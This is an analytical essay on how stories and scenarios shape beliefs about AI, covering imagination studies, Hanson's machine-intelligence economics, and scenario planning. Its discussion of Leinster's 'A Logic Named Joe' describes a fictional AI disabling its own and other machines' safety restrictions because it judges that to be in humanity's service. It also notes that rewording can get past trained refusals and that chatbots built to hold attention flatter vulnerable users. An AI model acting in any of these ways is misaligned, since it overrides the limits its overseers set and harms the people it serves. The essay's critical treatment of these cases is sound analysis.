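Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a cause or motive to explain it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 American undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined Carter winning rated a Carter victory as more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Some also had to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference.

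Carroll then asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a successful college football team having either a good season or a bad one. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict more wins. Imagining a good season may have influenced the students less than the first prediction suggests, or it may not have affected their answers to a question that required them to think about each match.

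Other researchers had people explain an event instead of only picturing it. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, participants read the case history of a psychiatric patient and explained why the patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew they hadn't been told what really happened to the patient, but they still came to think the event they had explained was more likely. Later experiments found the same effect for elections, sport and theories about society, and in one the extra confidence lasted at least a week.

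Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed these studies and proposed a single explanation for their results. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. While doing this, they look for supporting evidence, interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour and neglect the alternatives. They remain more confident in it even after they stop assuming it is true. If Koehler is right, any task that requires people to treat a claim as true for a while makes them more confident in it, and reading a novel requires this for hours.

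In most of these experiments people wrote their own explanations, whereas a reader gets them from an author. Readers are probably affected too, since Tešić and Hahn write that studies have consistently found people to be more confident in an event when someone gives them an explanation for it. Simple explanations are especially convincing, and a novelist who needs readers to follow the plot has a strong reason to provide simple ones, whatever the real causes would be.

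### Why a second story helps

If imagining one outcome makes people overconfident, imagining another might correct this. Earlier studies had done so by asking people to consider the opposite of what they had just explained. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) tested whether the alternative had to be the opposite.

In their first study, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, including each man's answers to a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious actions. Both men had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the material showed no connection between risk-taking and success. The students then explained why risk-taking might make firefighters better, why it might make them worse, or why it might not matter. Afterward they gave their own opinion on a scale from 1 (risk-takers do much worse) to 13 (risk-takers do much better), with 7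 meaning no connection.

Students who explained nothing averaged 8.2. Those who explained why risk-takers would do better averaged 10.1, and those who explained why risk-takers would do worse averaged 5.9. Groups that explained two of the possibilities averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, regardless of which two or in what order, so the second explanation had removed the effect of the first.

Hirt and Markman concluded that working out a second possibility gets people to consider further ones. When students who had explained two possibilities gave their reasons, they often mentioned others they had never had to explain. They do not seem to have been averaging the two, because students who had explained "worse" and "no connection" did not give lower answers than students who had explained "better" and "no connection". They also do not seem to have chosen the middle of the scale out of confusion,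 because their answers were not at the midpoint and they were as confident as everyone else.

In the second study, 548 students read about an upcoming match between two invented school football teams, Norwood and Medway. Some then explained two versions of the same result, such as a narrow Norwood win and an easy one. Those who explained two Norwood wins still remembered more facts in Norwood's favour than other students did, but their predictions favoured Norwood no more than those of students who had explained nothing. Explaining a second version was enough to correct their predictions, even though the same team won in both.

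For the third study, during the 1993 baseball season, Hirt and Markman asked 115 people who knew and liked the sport how likely the Montreal Expos were to win their seven-team division.

| Teams whose victory people had explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a different team or teams of their own choice | 45% |
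| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

An effect of 23 percentage points is large, given that people had only written down reasons why a team might win. Explaining a Marlins win made little difference because the Marlins were a new team that nobody expected to do well. Hirt and Markman think that people who struggle to explain an implausible alternative take the difficulty as a sign that there are no good alternatives, and so remain confident in their original outcome.

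Yudkowsky and Soares challenge their readers to write a detailed story in which the development of superhuman AI goes well. Writing a plausible one will probably make a reader less certain of disaster, but a reader who fails may remain just as certain. The failure could mean that no good outcome is realistic, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, or that the reader isn't good at inventing stories about AI, and the reader can't easily tell which.

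A second explanation also has a limited benefit, because it only brought people back to the opinion they would have held if they had explained nothing, and that opinion could be wrong. The firefighters' test answers showed no connection between risk-taking and success, but even students who had explained nothing thought risk-takers did slightly better.

### When experts imagine many futures

Consultants sell scenario exercises by promising that businesspeople who imagine a wider range of futures will be less overconfident. Philip Tetlock tried the method on the political experts he was studying and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. Caplan, in *Mind Wide Open*, summarises what happened when the experts worked through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy.

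Before the exercise, the probabilities the experts gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards the experts rated every outcome as more likely, and for Canada the average expert's probabilities added up to 158%. They had also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate. Tetlock describes how an expert goes from the vague idea of a break-up to a particular one in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario and Alberta flirts with the United States. The details are vivid, and it takes effort to keep the other possibilities in mind.

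Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but it wouldn't necessarily restore the original estimates. Suppose an expert starts by giving each of four outcomes 25%. If the exercise raises all four to 39.5%, dividing by 1.58 brings each back to 25%. But if it raises only the most vivid one, to 83%, dividing leaves that one at about 53%, which is still far too high, and the others at about 16%.

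Hirt and Markman's students and baseball fans became more sensible when they imagined a second outcome, while Tetlock's experts became less sensible when they imagined many. The way the researchers asked for estimates may explain part of this difference. Hirt and Markman's football scale ran from a certain Norwood win to a certain Medway win, so nobody could raise the chances of both teams. In the baseball study, they asked about only one team's chances. If they had asked about all seven teams, the totals might also have come to well over 100%. Tetlock asked about all the outcomes, so he could see that the experts had raised some estimates without lowering others.

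The studies also differ on whether knowledge helps. Hirt and Markman found that people who knew more about baseball or football changed their estimates less after explaining a result. Tetlock found the largest errors among experts on the topic who were also "foxes", his name for open-minded people who don't rely on one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better than the theory-driven "hedgehogs", but hedgehogs did better in these cases, where they were right to dismiss the odd scenarios. Perhaps a specialist who enjoys considering possibilities can make almost any of them sound convincing.

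In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow found that hedgehogs, here professional observers of world politics with strong theoretical commitments and a preference for settled explanations, were more likely to reject suggestions that historical events had nearly turned out differently. Someone who refuses to consider odd scenarios will make fewer errors of the kind Tetlock found, but will also be unprepared when something odd happens, as it often has in the recent history of AI.

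Training seems to help people use scenarios without these errors. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a forecasting tournament that gave participants less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. Each kind of training improved accuracy by around 10%. The scenario training taught people to explore their assumptions, identify what drives events and consider the best and worst cases. It also taught them that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, the rule Tetlock's experts had broken. Scenarios as such are therefore not to blame for his results, and people can benefit from imagining several futures if they also have to divide a fixed amount of probability among them.

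Some evidence suggests that such lessons last outside the laboratory. Sellier et al. (2019) studied people who had played games designed to reduce bias through practice and personal feedback. The players later made better decisions in a case exercise, apparently because they spent less effort looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. The exercise did not involve reading a story, but Koehler attributes the effects of imagination to the same one-sided search.

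### What people believe after reading fiction

In the experiments so far, people thought about an event described in a few sentences or built their own explanation of it. Other psychologists have used complete stories and measured what readers believed afterwards. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments on transportation, their term for how absorbed a reader becomes in a story. Readers who were more absorbed afterwards held beliefs closer to those the story implied, and they noticed fewer passages that seemed false. Whether Green and Brock described the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

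To check whether people who already agreed with the story had simply enjoyed it more, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed. These readers' beliefs moved less towards the story, so absorption seems to be at least part of the cause. The finding about labels fits Yudkowsky's complaint that people who know *The Terminator* is fiction still reason as if it were history.

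Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues put true and false statements about the world into short stories, and later gave the readers a general knowledge test. Readers gave some of the false statements as answers, and sometimes thought they had known them before reading the story. This may matter more for hard science fiction than for fantasy, because readers have good reason to trust much of its science. Someone who learns some accurate computing from Heinlein may also come away believing that a machine will become conscious once it has enough components.

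It is less clear whether people read science fiction less carefully than other fiction. In *The genre effect*, Gavaler and Johnson (2017) gave people a story set either in the present or in a science fiction world. According to Fenton-Hathaway, about 150 volunteers read passages of about 1,000 words that were nearly identical except for the setting, with a door changed to an airlock and a diner to a mess hall on a space station. Readers of the science fiction version had a lower opinion of the writing, made less effort to understand the characters but more to understand the world, and did worse on a comprehension test. Gavaler titled his blog post about the study "Science Fiction Makes You Stupid", which he admitted was flashier than the findings. He thought the setting led readers to expect a simple story and read it accordingly.

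The result did not hold up well when the same researchers tried again. In *The literary genre effect* (2020), Gavaler and Johnson changed just one word between two versions of a story. According to The Independent's *Scientists behind ‘sci-fi makes you stupid’ study refute original research*, 204 people read a story in which the narrator watches either "my daughter" or "my robot" polish a wine glass behind a bar. Readers of the two versions understood the story equally well, thought equally highly of it and made the same effort to understand the characters. Those who read about the robot again worked harder to understand the story's world, and the readers who worked hardest at this were also the most engaged.

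"Refute" is a little strong, because the 2020 study was not an exact repeat. A single robot in a bar may not lead readers to expect a simple story the way airlocks and a space station do. But the later result still rules out the general claim that people read carelessly as soon as they recognise science fiction. In both studies, readers made an extra effort to understand the invented world, so that finding is more trustworthy. It is also encouraging for anyone who hopes that readers will think about how a fictional technology would work.

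Both studies also relied on very few texts, so we can't learn much from them about a whole genre. Another well-known result shows the risk. In 2013 David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading literary fiction makes people better at understanding what others think and feel. Language Log's *“Literary” vs. “popular” fiction again* notes that they had chosen a small number of texts to represent literary fiction, popular fiction and nonfiction. Three research groups later repeated the experiment with the same texts and did not get the same result.

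### How far this applies to a long scenario about AI

None of these researchers measured whether a story changed what people expect from AI. Gavaler and Johnson's readers read about a robot, but they answered questions about the story, not about real robots. Applying the results to AI requires some guesswork. The effect of explaining or imagining an event is the safest to apply, since different researchers have found it across many topics and in people who knew the topic well. There is no obvious reason why AI would be an exception. If anything, people may rely more on their imagination when they think about AI than about baseball, where they can look up how each team did last year.

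Reading a long scenario differs from a laboratory task in ways that could strengthen or weaken the story's influence. Participants typically read for a few minutes and give an estimate soon afterwards. Someone who spends an evening with a detailed scenario has time to check its sources, notice a weak step and discuss it with a friend who disagrees. But they also spend the evening assuming that each step has happened so that they can follow the next one, and Koehler thinks this kind of assumption causes the overconfidence. The experiments were too short to show which of these matters more.

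Errors are also harder to identify here. Tversky and Kahneman knew their subjects had made a mistake, because a flood with an earthquake can't be more probable than a flood. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to AI automating most research by 2030, then reads a scenario about it and raises the estimate to 25%. The story's vividness may have swayed them, or they may have learned about a bottleneck that companies are close to removing. Most people who forecast AI in the past two years expected too little progress, so a story that raised their estimates might have made them more accurate, even if they changed their minds for bad reasons.

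A researcher could separate the effect of the evidence from that of the storytelling by giving some readers the evidence as a story and others the same evidence as a plain list, then comparing their estimates. If both groups gave 25%, the evidence would explain the change. If the story readers gave 25% and the list readers 15%, the extra ten points would probably have come from the storytelling. The researcher could also ask each reader which is more probable, the outcome alone or the outcome together with the scenario's explanation of it, as Tversky and Kahneman did with Mr F.'s heart attack. Choosing the second would be an error however AI develops.

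Experiments with films are also difficult because it is hard to find people who haven't already seen some. If researchers showed *The Terminator* to half of a group and found no effect, the film might have no influence, or it might have influenced both halves years earlier. The experiment would measure only the effect of one more viewing. Yudkowsky was worried about what people have absorbed over a lifetime, which a single laboratory session does not test well.

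The simplest precaution an individual reader can take is to write down probabilities for several outcomes before starting a scenario and again after finishing it, making sure they total 100% both times. If the scenario's ending has gained 15 points, the other outcomes must have lost 15 between them, and the reader can ask what in the text counted against each one. Often nothing did, and the author just didn't mention them.

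## How can a speculation be tied to what is already known?

Comparing their probabilities before and after reading a scenario shows readers how much it changed their views, but not whether the change was justified. To judge that, they have to compare each part of the scenario with what people already know. For a story about AI, some of that knowledge is about computers, but much of it is about wages, laws, companies and families.

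### One strange assumption and ordinary economics

Robin Hanson complained that the economics in hard science fiction is laughable, and that economists who look more than a few years ahead stop thinking about particular technologies and assume the economy will keep working much as it does today. He wanted to fill this gap with an "economics of science fiction", in which an economist would take seriously a technology that novelists like to imagine and work out its effects with standard economic tools. Readers could still doubt the technology, but the rest of the analysis would come from theory that other economists know how to check.

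Hanson's 1998 growth model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, is a good example. It assumes that computers will eventually be cheap and capable enough to do most human work. Economists have recognised since at least 1821 that such machines could dramatically affect wages, yet in practice machines have mostly made workers more valuable. The model allows for both, because a machine replaces the person whose job it does but helps people in the remaining jobs. If a computer takes over a hospital's records, the clerk is out of work, but the surgeon can treat more patients and the hospital will pay more to keep her.

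In the simplest version, the economy's output *Y* is

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵅ × *K*ᵝ × *M*ᵞ

where *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, such as factories, roads and training. The exponents measure how much output depends on each. With α at 0.25, for example, 1% more labour yields about 0.25% more output. The science fiction enters in one line:

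*L* = *H* + *U*

Here *H* is human labour and *U* is labour by machines intelligent enough to do the same work. While such machines cost more than people, nobody builds them, so *U* is zero and wages rise with output per person. Once they are cheap enough, no employer will pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job, so wages fall with the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, wages after ten years are about 3% of what they were.

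Growth speeds up at the same time. If technology improves at a rate *a*, the human population grows at *h* and computer prices fall at *p*, steady growth is

(*a* + α*h* + γ*p*) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Hanson picked figures he considered conservative: *a* = 0.01, *h* = 0.015, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, and computer prices that halve every two years, which makes *p* about 0.347. Before intelligent machines, growth is

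(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3% a year. Afterwards, the 0.25 that used to belong to slowly multiplying people belongs to rapidly cheapening computers, so α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 0.45

At 45% a year, output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

Machines don't take over every job at once, so Hanson built a second version in which people's advantage over machines varies by job, and machines first take the jobs where it is smallest. The transition can still be quick. If people's advantage is three times as large in jobs three-quarters of the way up the range as in jobs a quarter of the way up, and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years.

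Because the assumptions are explicit, anyone can change one and see what happens. Suppose customers will always pay extra for some services from a real person, so that 0.05 of the original 0.25 stays with humans. Output still grows very fast, doubling every 27 months, but wages now rise with the economy instead of collapsing. This assumption about taste hardly affects the conclusion about growth but almost completely determines the one about wages. A novelist who wrote about mass poverty among workers would also have to assume something about that taste, probably without noticing.

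Hanson also admits that his model is simplified. In it, machines never wear out, new ones are ready immediately, and nobody creates new kinds of jobs. Falling wages don't have to mean poverty, because people who own a fixed share of the machines could still grow richer.

He was less successful with dates. To show that such growth wasn't absurd, he extrapolated from earlier accelerations in economic history and got a median date of around 2025 for the change to an economy that doubles every year or two. In 2026 world output is still growing by only a few percent a year. That counts against the extrapolation, which he had warned was very uncertain, but not against the model, which only describes what happens once the machines are cheap enough.

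### The Age of Em and its critics

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson extended this approach to a whole society. He supposes that someone scans a human brain in microscopic detail and runs a working simulation of it on a computer. He calls the simulated person an "em", short for emulation. An em thinks and works much like the original human, but a company can copy it, delete it or run it a thousand times faster.

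In *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains the economics with the example of a company that needs a thousand programmers. It can find one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times. Companies will keep adding copies as long as a copy earns more than its computer costs to rent, so wages fall to roughly that cost. The company can also give its ems holidays while losing little working time. One em takes every day off, and each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it. The copies work for 24 hours, and then the company deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays, but at any given moment 99.9% of the company's ems are working.

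Hanson expected the em economy to double about once a month and the age to last a year or two by human clocks. His scenario is detailed enough to include two pages on how people of that time might swear, but he put the chance of it happening exactly as described at well under one in a thousand. He expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and in at least 10% overall. Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, notes that futurists usually write several scenarios to cover a range of outcomes. Hanson wrote one, choosing the most likely option at each point, or the simplest if none was clearly most likely.

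The weakest part is Hanson's premise that ems would arrive before AI that could do the same work. He had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability. At 5% every twenty years, reaching human ability would take 400 years. Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who expected human-level AI much sooner. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson hadn't asked any neuroscientists when brain emulation would be possible. Hanson had also cited a study of crop productivity to argue that more funding would not speed up AI very much.

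Ten years later, the evidence clearly favors Alexander's side of this argument. AI agents write software and prove theorems, while researchers are still a long way from emulating a human. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no method can yet record every signal of every neuron in any organism's whole brain. Researchers have mapped the wiring of adult fruit flies, and the cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and researchers would still have to find out how the neurons behave.

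In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he claimed expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next big change, and less on how likely that was. An author can reasonably focus on the first question, but a reader deciding what to expect needs answers to both.

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan accepted Hanson's premise but disputed the reasoning that followed. He asked why companies wouldn't copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson's ems fall in love and form clans, but Caplan thought that if companies chose workers this way and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong.

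Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan lowered his figure to 80%. Hanson then did his own count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He set aside four of the 23 quotations Caplan had picked and found that Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Six of those 12 disagreements came from the assumption that ems would be like robots, and without it Caplan would have rejected a little under a third. Hanson added that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and that Caplan had cited no research to the contrary. The audit identified an assumption that was behind half of the disagreements and that someone could study in human workers today, though it didn't settle who was right.

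Caplan and Hanson also disagreed about growth. Caplan called the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim", since zoning rules or a shortage of some natural resource could slow growth. Hanson notes in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan seems to accept that standard growth models can predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. They disagree about whether real-world conditions would allow that growth.

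Another of Caplan's objections sets two of Hanson's claims against each other. Hanson hopes that ems will leave ordinary humans alone as rich retirees, much as people today don't rob pensioners. But he also has ems living through thousands of years in a single human year. If each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations pass in that year, the chance that one of them does so is

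1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

Some of Hanson's conclusions don't depend on ems. Sandberg thinks labour that companies can copy would make the economy grow radically, whether it came from scanned brains or from AI. Companies can copy AI agents, so Hanson's work on copying and wages is still worth reading. His conclusions about sleep, romance and clans don't carry over to AI, because they depend on ems being human. Alexander suspected that Hanson had kept his ems human for the same reason novelists do, because readers find it hard to care about anything else.

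### A procedure for one reader

Hanson's critics did most of what a careful reader has to do with any speculation, though in no particular order. The whole job looks like this:

1. State the premise in a sentence.
2. List every further assumption that the outcome needs.
3. Mark each one as established, extrapolated or invented.
4. Remove whatever only the plot needs.
5. Check the mechanism that remains against current evidence.
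6. Write a rival version with the same premise and a different outcome.
7. Derive something that somebody could observe and that would help to tell the versions apart.

An assumption is established if people have already observed what it describes. It is extrapolated if it continues a trend or takes a known effect further than anyone has checked. It is invented if only the author's imagination supports it. Hanson's assumption that computer prices will keep falling is extrapolated, while his assumption of a complete working scan of a human brain was much closer to invented in 2016. Inventing an assumption is fine, but a conclusion that depends on it can't be better supported than the assumption itself.

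### Working through "A Logic Named Joe"

Murray Leinster's story *A Logic Named Joe* (1946) is good practice material because so much of it now looks familiar. Every home has a "logic", a screen with keys that connects to a vast shared store of facts. People use their logics for phone calls, weather forecasts and homework, and "censor circuits" block harmful questions.

A microscopic fault on the assembly line then gives one logic, Joe, an ambition to work as well as possible. Joe sees that logics could do far more for people, so, without malice, he disables the censor circuits and has every logic in town offer to solve any problem. A maintenance man jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife and gets a recipe for an undetectable poison. A drunk learns how to sober up in five minutes and makes a fortune from the method. A fourteen-year-old boy builds a counterfeiting machine, and the town has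 54 more robberies than usual in a day. Anyone can look up a neighbour's marriages and arrests. The technicians don't dare shut the system down, because every business runs on it. Finally the narrator, who repairs logics, asks a coin-operated one where to find the machine responsible, gets Joe's address, and hides Joe in his cellar.

The premise is that most homes will have a machine that answers any question, including questions whose answers nobody has written down. Leinster needs several more assumptions to get from there to the crime wave:

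| Assumption | Mark in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people can question a machine that draws on a huge body of recorded knowledge | Established | Chatbots do this |
| The machine can combine known facts into discoveries | Established in mathematics, extrapolated for much else | AI systems prove new theorems, but a new drug still needs trials |
| Its answers are always right | Invented | Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence |
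| A separate part blocks dangerous questions | Partly established | Companies use filters, but they also train the model itself to refuse |
| An accident gives a single machine its own ambition | Invented | Millions of people use copies of the same model |
| That machine can lift the restrictions on all the others | Invented | One person's chat normally doesn't change the model other people use |
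| Nobody can afford to switch the system off | Extrapolated | Many businesses rely on AI, but most could still manage without it |

Some details in Leinster's story are there only for the plot. A single machine causes all the trouble so that the narrator can end it by taking that machine away in a van. The answers are always right so that every customer gets spectacular results and the coin-operated logic identifies Joe. The narrator's former girlfriend Laurine can also be set aside, although her search for him raises a fair point about privacy.

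Even without Joe, a machine that is good at solving problems will also be good at solving harmful ones, so a lot depends on its restrictions. Leinster's narrator makes much the same point when he says that working out how to poison someone's wife differs only in degree from working out a cube root. Removing the factory fault from the scenario makes the danger larger, if anything. When everyone uses copies of one model, a flaw from its training is in all of them, and putting one machine in a cellar wouldn't remove it.

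The next step is to compare how the restrictions work. Leinster's are circuits, and they seem never to fail while they are switched on. Real restrictions are less definite. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI trains its models towards those principles, but conceded in the October 2025 version that the models in public use did not yet fully reflect them. A trained refusal is a strong tendency, and users can sometimes get round it by rewording a request. Nobody in the story has to reword a request, because Joe has removed the restrictions. Companies also run separate filters, which are closer to Leinster's circuits, but those miss things too.

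Joe's motive also differs from what companies intend. He bypasses the censor circuits because they hamper the service he thinks logics should give humanity. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The company wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. To find out whether a model complies, researchers would have to put it in situations where obeying a restriction makes it less helpful.

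The rival version keeps the premise but drops the perfect answers. All the censor circuits work. A lonely man tells his logic that the neighbours are plotting against him, which isn't a forbidden topic. The logic's makers trained it to keep people talking, and people talk longer to a machine that agrees with them. The logic agrees with him, and within a month he has stopped opening the door.

Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) describes chatbots, built to hold users' attention, that often validate what vulnerable people already think. It links them to incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm and psychosis. Such reports show that this harm can occur, but not how often. Leinster's story doesn't include it, because his logics cause trouble by giving correct answers. Someone who had prepared for chatbots by reading only this story would have restricted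 information about poisons but overlooked the danger of flattery.

The two versions suggest different tests. If Leinster's mechanism is real, a chatbot without restrictions should help people do harmful things they couldn't otherwise manage. Researchers could set volunteers a harmless task that requires similar skills, give half of them such a chatbot and the other half only a search engine, and compare the results. If both groups did equally well, the chatbot would not be extending people's abilities as Joe did. To test the rival version, researchers could present a model with the same false belief twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If it agreed with the user 40% of the time and with the stranger 10% of the time, the 30-point difference would measure its bias towards the user.

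Counting robberies, as the narrator does, would be a poor test because crime rises and falls for many reasons, and nobody can switch off every chatbot's restrictions for one Sunday to see what happens.

### What grounding can't do

Expertise in one field doesn't prevent mistakes in another. Hanson trained in both physics and economics, but critics still found him weak on brains. In *Age of Em Criticism*, he quotes the physicist Richard Jones, who argued that because brains evolved rather than being designed, we can't expect them to have a neat digital layer that a programmer could copy while ignoring the molecules underneath. Jones also doubted that social science is robust enough to describe a society of ems. Hanson replied that he would rather rely on experts in each field than on Jones's general scepticism, and that brain scientists do apply familiar design principles to brains.

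That is a sensible policy, but an outsider still has to decide which experts to cite, and may rely on evidence with little bearing on AI, such as crop yields. Luu found that the better predictors knew their own subject in detail, while a speculation about AI usually involves several subjects. The person speculating can at least mark the assumptions outside their field and ask someone else about them.

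Experts in the same field can also disagree widely. *The Economics of Transformative AI* recounts the economist Daron Acemoglu's prediction that AI would raise economic growth by 0.07% a year. In Hanson's model, intelligent machines raise it by about 40 percentage points. Both used standard economic methods, but much of the gap comes from their assumptions about how much human work machines will do, which can't be derived from economic theory.

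Current knowledge can also mislead when the field is moving quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents were "slop" and would take another decade to work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. A novelist who had based a story on his October opinion would have put useful agents in the mid-2030s. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a researcher at METR wrote that forecasts made on 14 January 2026 about AI's progress in software engineering already seemed "much too conservative" a month later.

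Each mark in the procedure therefore needs a date. In 2016, a careful reader of Leinster's story would probably have marked as "invented" the idea that a general question-answering machine could make discoveries. That mark would have been correct, but it would not have been a good reason to discard the idea. A rule that allowed only established assumptions would have excluded much of what AI has done since.

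A speculation can be consistent throughout and still start from an unlikely assumption. Sandberg worried that Hanson's *The Age of Em* looked too much like what the philosopher Alfred Nordmann called "if-then ethics", in which people make an outrageous assumption and work out what follows. Nordmann considers this a waste of intellectual effort. Sandberg thinks there are fairly strong arguments that brain emulation is plausible, and wished Hanson had spent more time on them.

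Hanson's own probabilities show how much depends on the premise. If his analysis is useless whenever his key assumptions fail, then

chance it is useful = chance the assumptions hold × chance it is useful if they hold

and his figures of 10% and 30% imply that he gave the assumptions about one chance in three. Hanson, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, later quoted the overall figure as 5% and raised it to 80%. He had not learned of a breakthrough in brain scanning. He had become more confident that AI software would improve gradually, leaving plenty of work for ems whenever they arrived, and he called the idea that one team might suddenly invent general AI "pretty crazy". What has happened since lies somewhere in between. No single team has taken over all mental work, but within a few years a handful of companies have built general-purpose models that can do a great deal of it.

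Someone who now gives ems only a 2% chance of arriving before AI can do most human work should give the society in Hanson's book a chance of at most 2%, however convincing its later arguments about em cities or em retirement are. Only evidence about brain emulation, or about how soon AI will do the same work, can raise that limit.

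## What do role-play, prototypes and simulated futures add?

Someone who examines a speculation alone can list only the assumptions and rival outcomes that occur to them. It took Caplan's objections to show how much of *The Age of Em* depends on what sort of people employers would copy. Organisers can use several methods to draw out such objections in advance, by having a group write about the same future, criticise it, act it out or try a mock-up of its technology. A few of these methods are supported by experiments. For most, the evidence is that participants or organisers thought the exercise was worthwhile.

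### Avin's comparison

Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, compared the main tools people use to think about where AI may lead. He first published the comparison in 2019. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| Tool | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Free imagination, open to almost anyone | Pull towards extremes, little accountability |
| Books by experts in one field | Detailed facts and arguments | Poor predictions, hard to combine across fields |
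| Expert surveys | Many answers can cancel out some biases | Poor predictions, questions easily misunderstood |
| Extrapolated trends | Measurements that few people dispute | Trends can bend or break |
| Workshops with experts and the public | Both groups shape the result | Expensive, and experts have little time |
| Video games | Players can try alternatives | Same faults as fiction, and small budgets |
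| Role-play | People with a stake in the future explore it together | Depends on who is in the room and who runs it |

Some of his reasons are new to this discussion. Films need something to show on camera, so they give AI a body, and audiences learn to picture robots when they should also think about software running on a network. Novelists write for buyers and critics, who rarely criticize a book for misleading people about the future. Surveys record what experts believe but not why, and the experts could all be wrong in the same way, as most of them recently were about the speed of AI progress.

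Avin concluded that no tool is best at everything, but that realistic role-play had received too little attention. He based this on his own judgement, without testing the tools against each other, and he later developed a role-play himself.

### Scenario planning from Kahn to Shell

The workshops in Avin's table grew out of scenario planning. Herman Kahn began writing scenarios of nuclear war in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that did research for the Air Force. No two nuclear powers had fought each other, so officers had no past cases to learn from. Kahn narrated how such a war might start and escalate, then asked what a government would do at each point and how the war might stop.

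In the early 1970s Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Shell wrote scenarios for its managers. He later wrote that the first attempts had not helped, because they only put numbers on uncertainties everyone already knew about. The team did better once it separated what was bound to happen from what was still open. Wack compared this to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which anyone can tell that towns downstream will flood within days. Demand for oil was rising fast, while some of the biggest producers already earned more than they could spend and had little reason to pump more. The team therefore treated a sharp rise in prices as close to certain, though it could not say when it would happen. When Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973 and prices roughly quadrupled within months, Shell's managers had already worked through a similar scenario.

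Planners now often choose two important uncertainties and combine them into four scenarios. A hospital might ask whether regulators will let AI read scans without a radiologist, and whether patients will accept this. A hospital that stops training radiologists will do well only if both answers are yes. One that reorganises its records so that either a person or an AI can read them will manage in all four scenarios. The hospital can compare these plans without estimating how likely each scenario is.

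*Patterns, anticipation and participatory futures* (2020) describes how the Next Generation Services project applied the method to AI. Participants imagined several AI futures and used them to show professional services firms what problems and opportunities might be coming. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, recommends learning from the IPCC, which pairs its narratives of the world's future with models of population and economic growth. Such models make it harder for a storyteller to have everything change at once.

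Shell's success is the usual evidence that scenario planning works, but it is one company and one price rise, and Wack told much of the story himself. Nobody knows what Shell would have done without the scenarios. A fair test would need many similar companies, with some chosen at random to use scenarios. Tetlock's experts became less accurate after working through scenarios, which is some reason for caution. But Tetlock scored probabilities rather than the decisions Wack wanted to improve, and a manager who overrates the chance of an oil shock may still be better prepared for one.

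### A session of Intelligence Rising

Participants in a scenario workshop all work on the same story, but role-play adds opponents, who want different things and don't know what the others will do. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes two years of role-play games, with between 3 and 70 players each. At first, players chose their own roles and actions, and a facilitator decided what happened. One facilitator ended a game's story in 2035, with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars.

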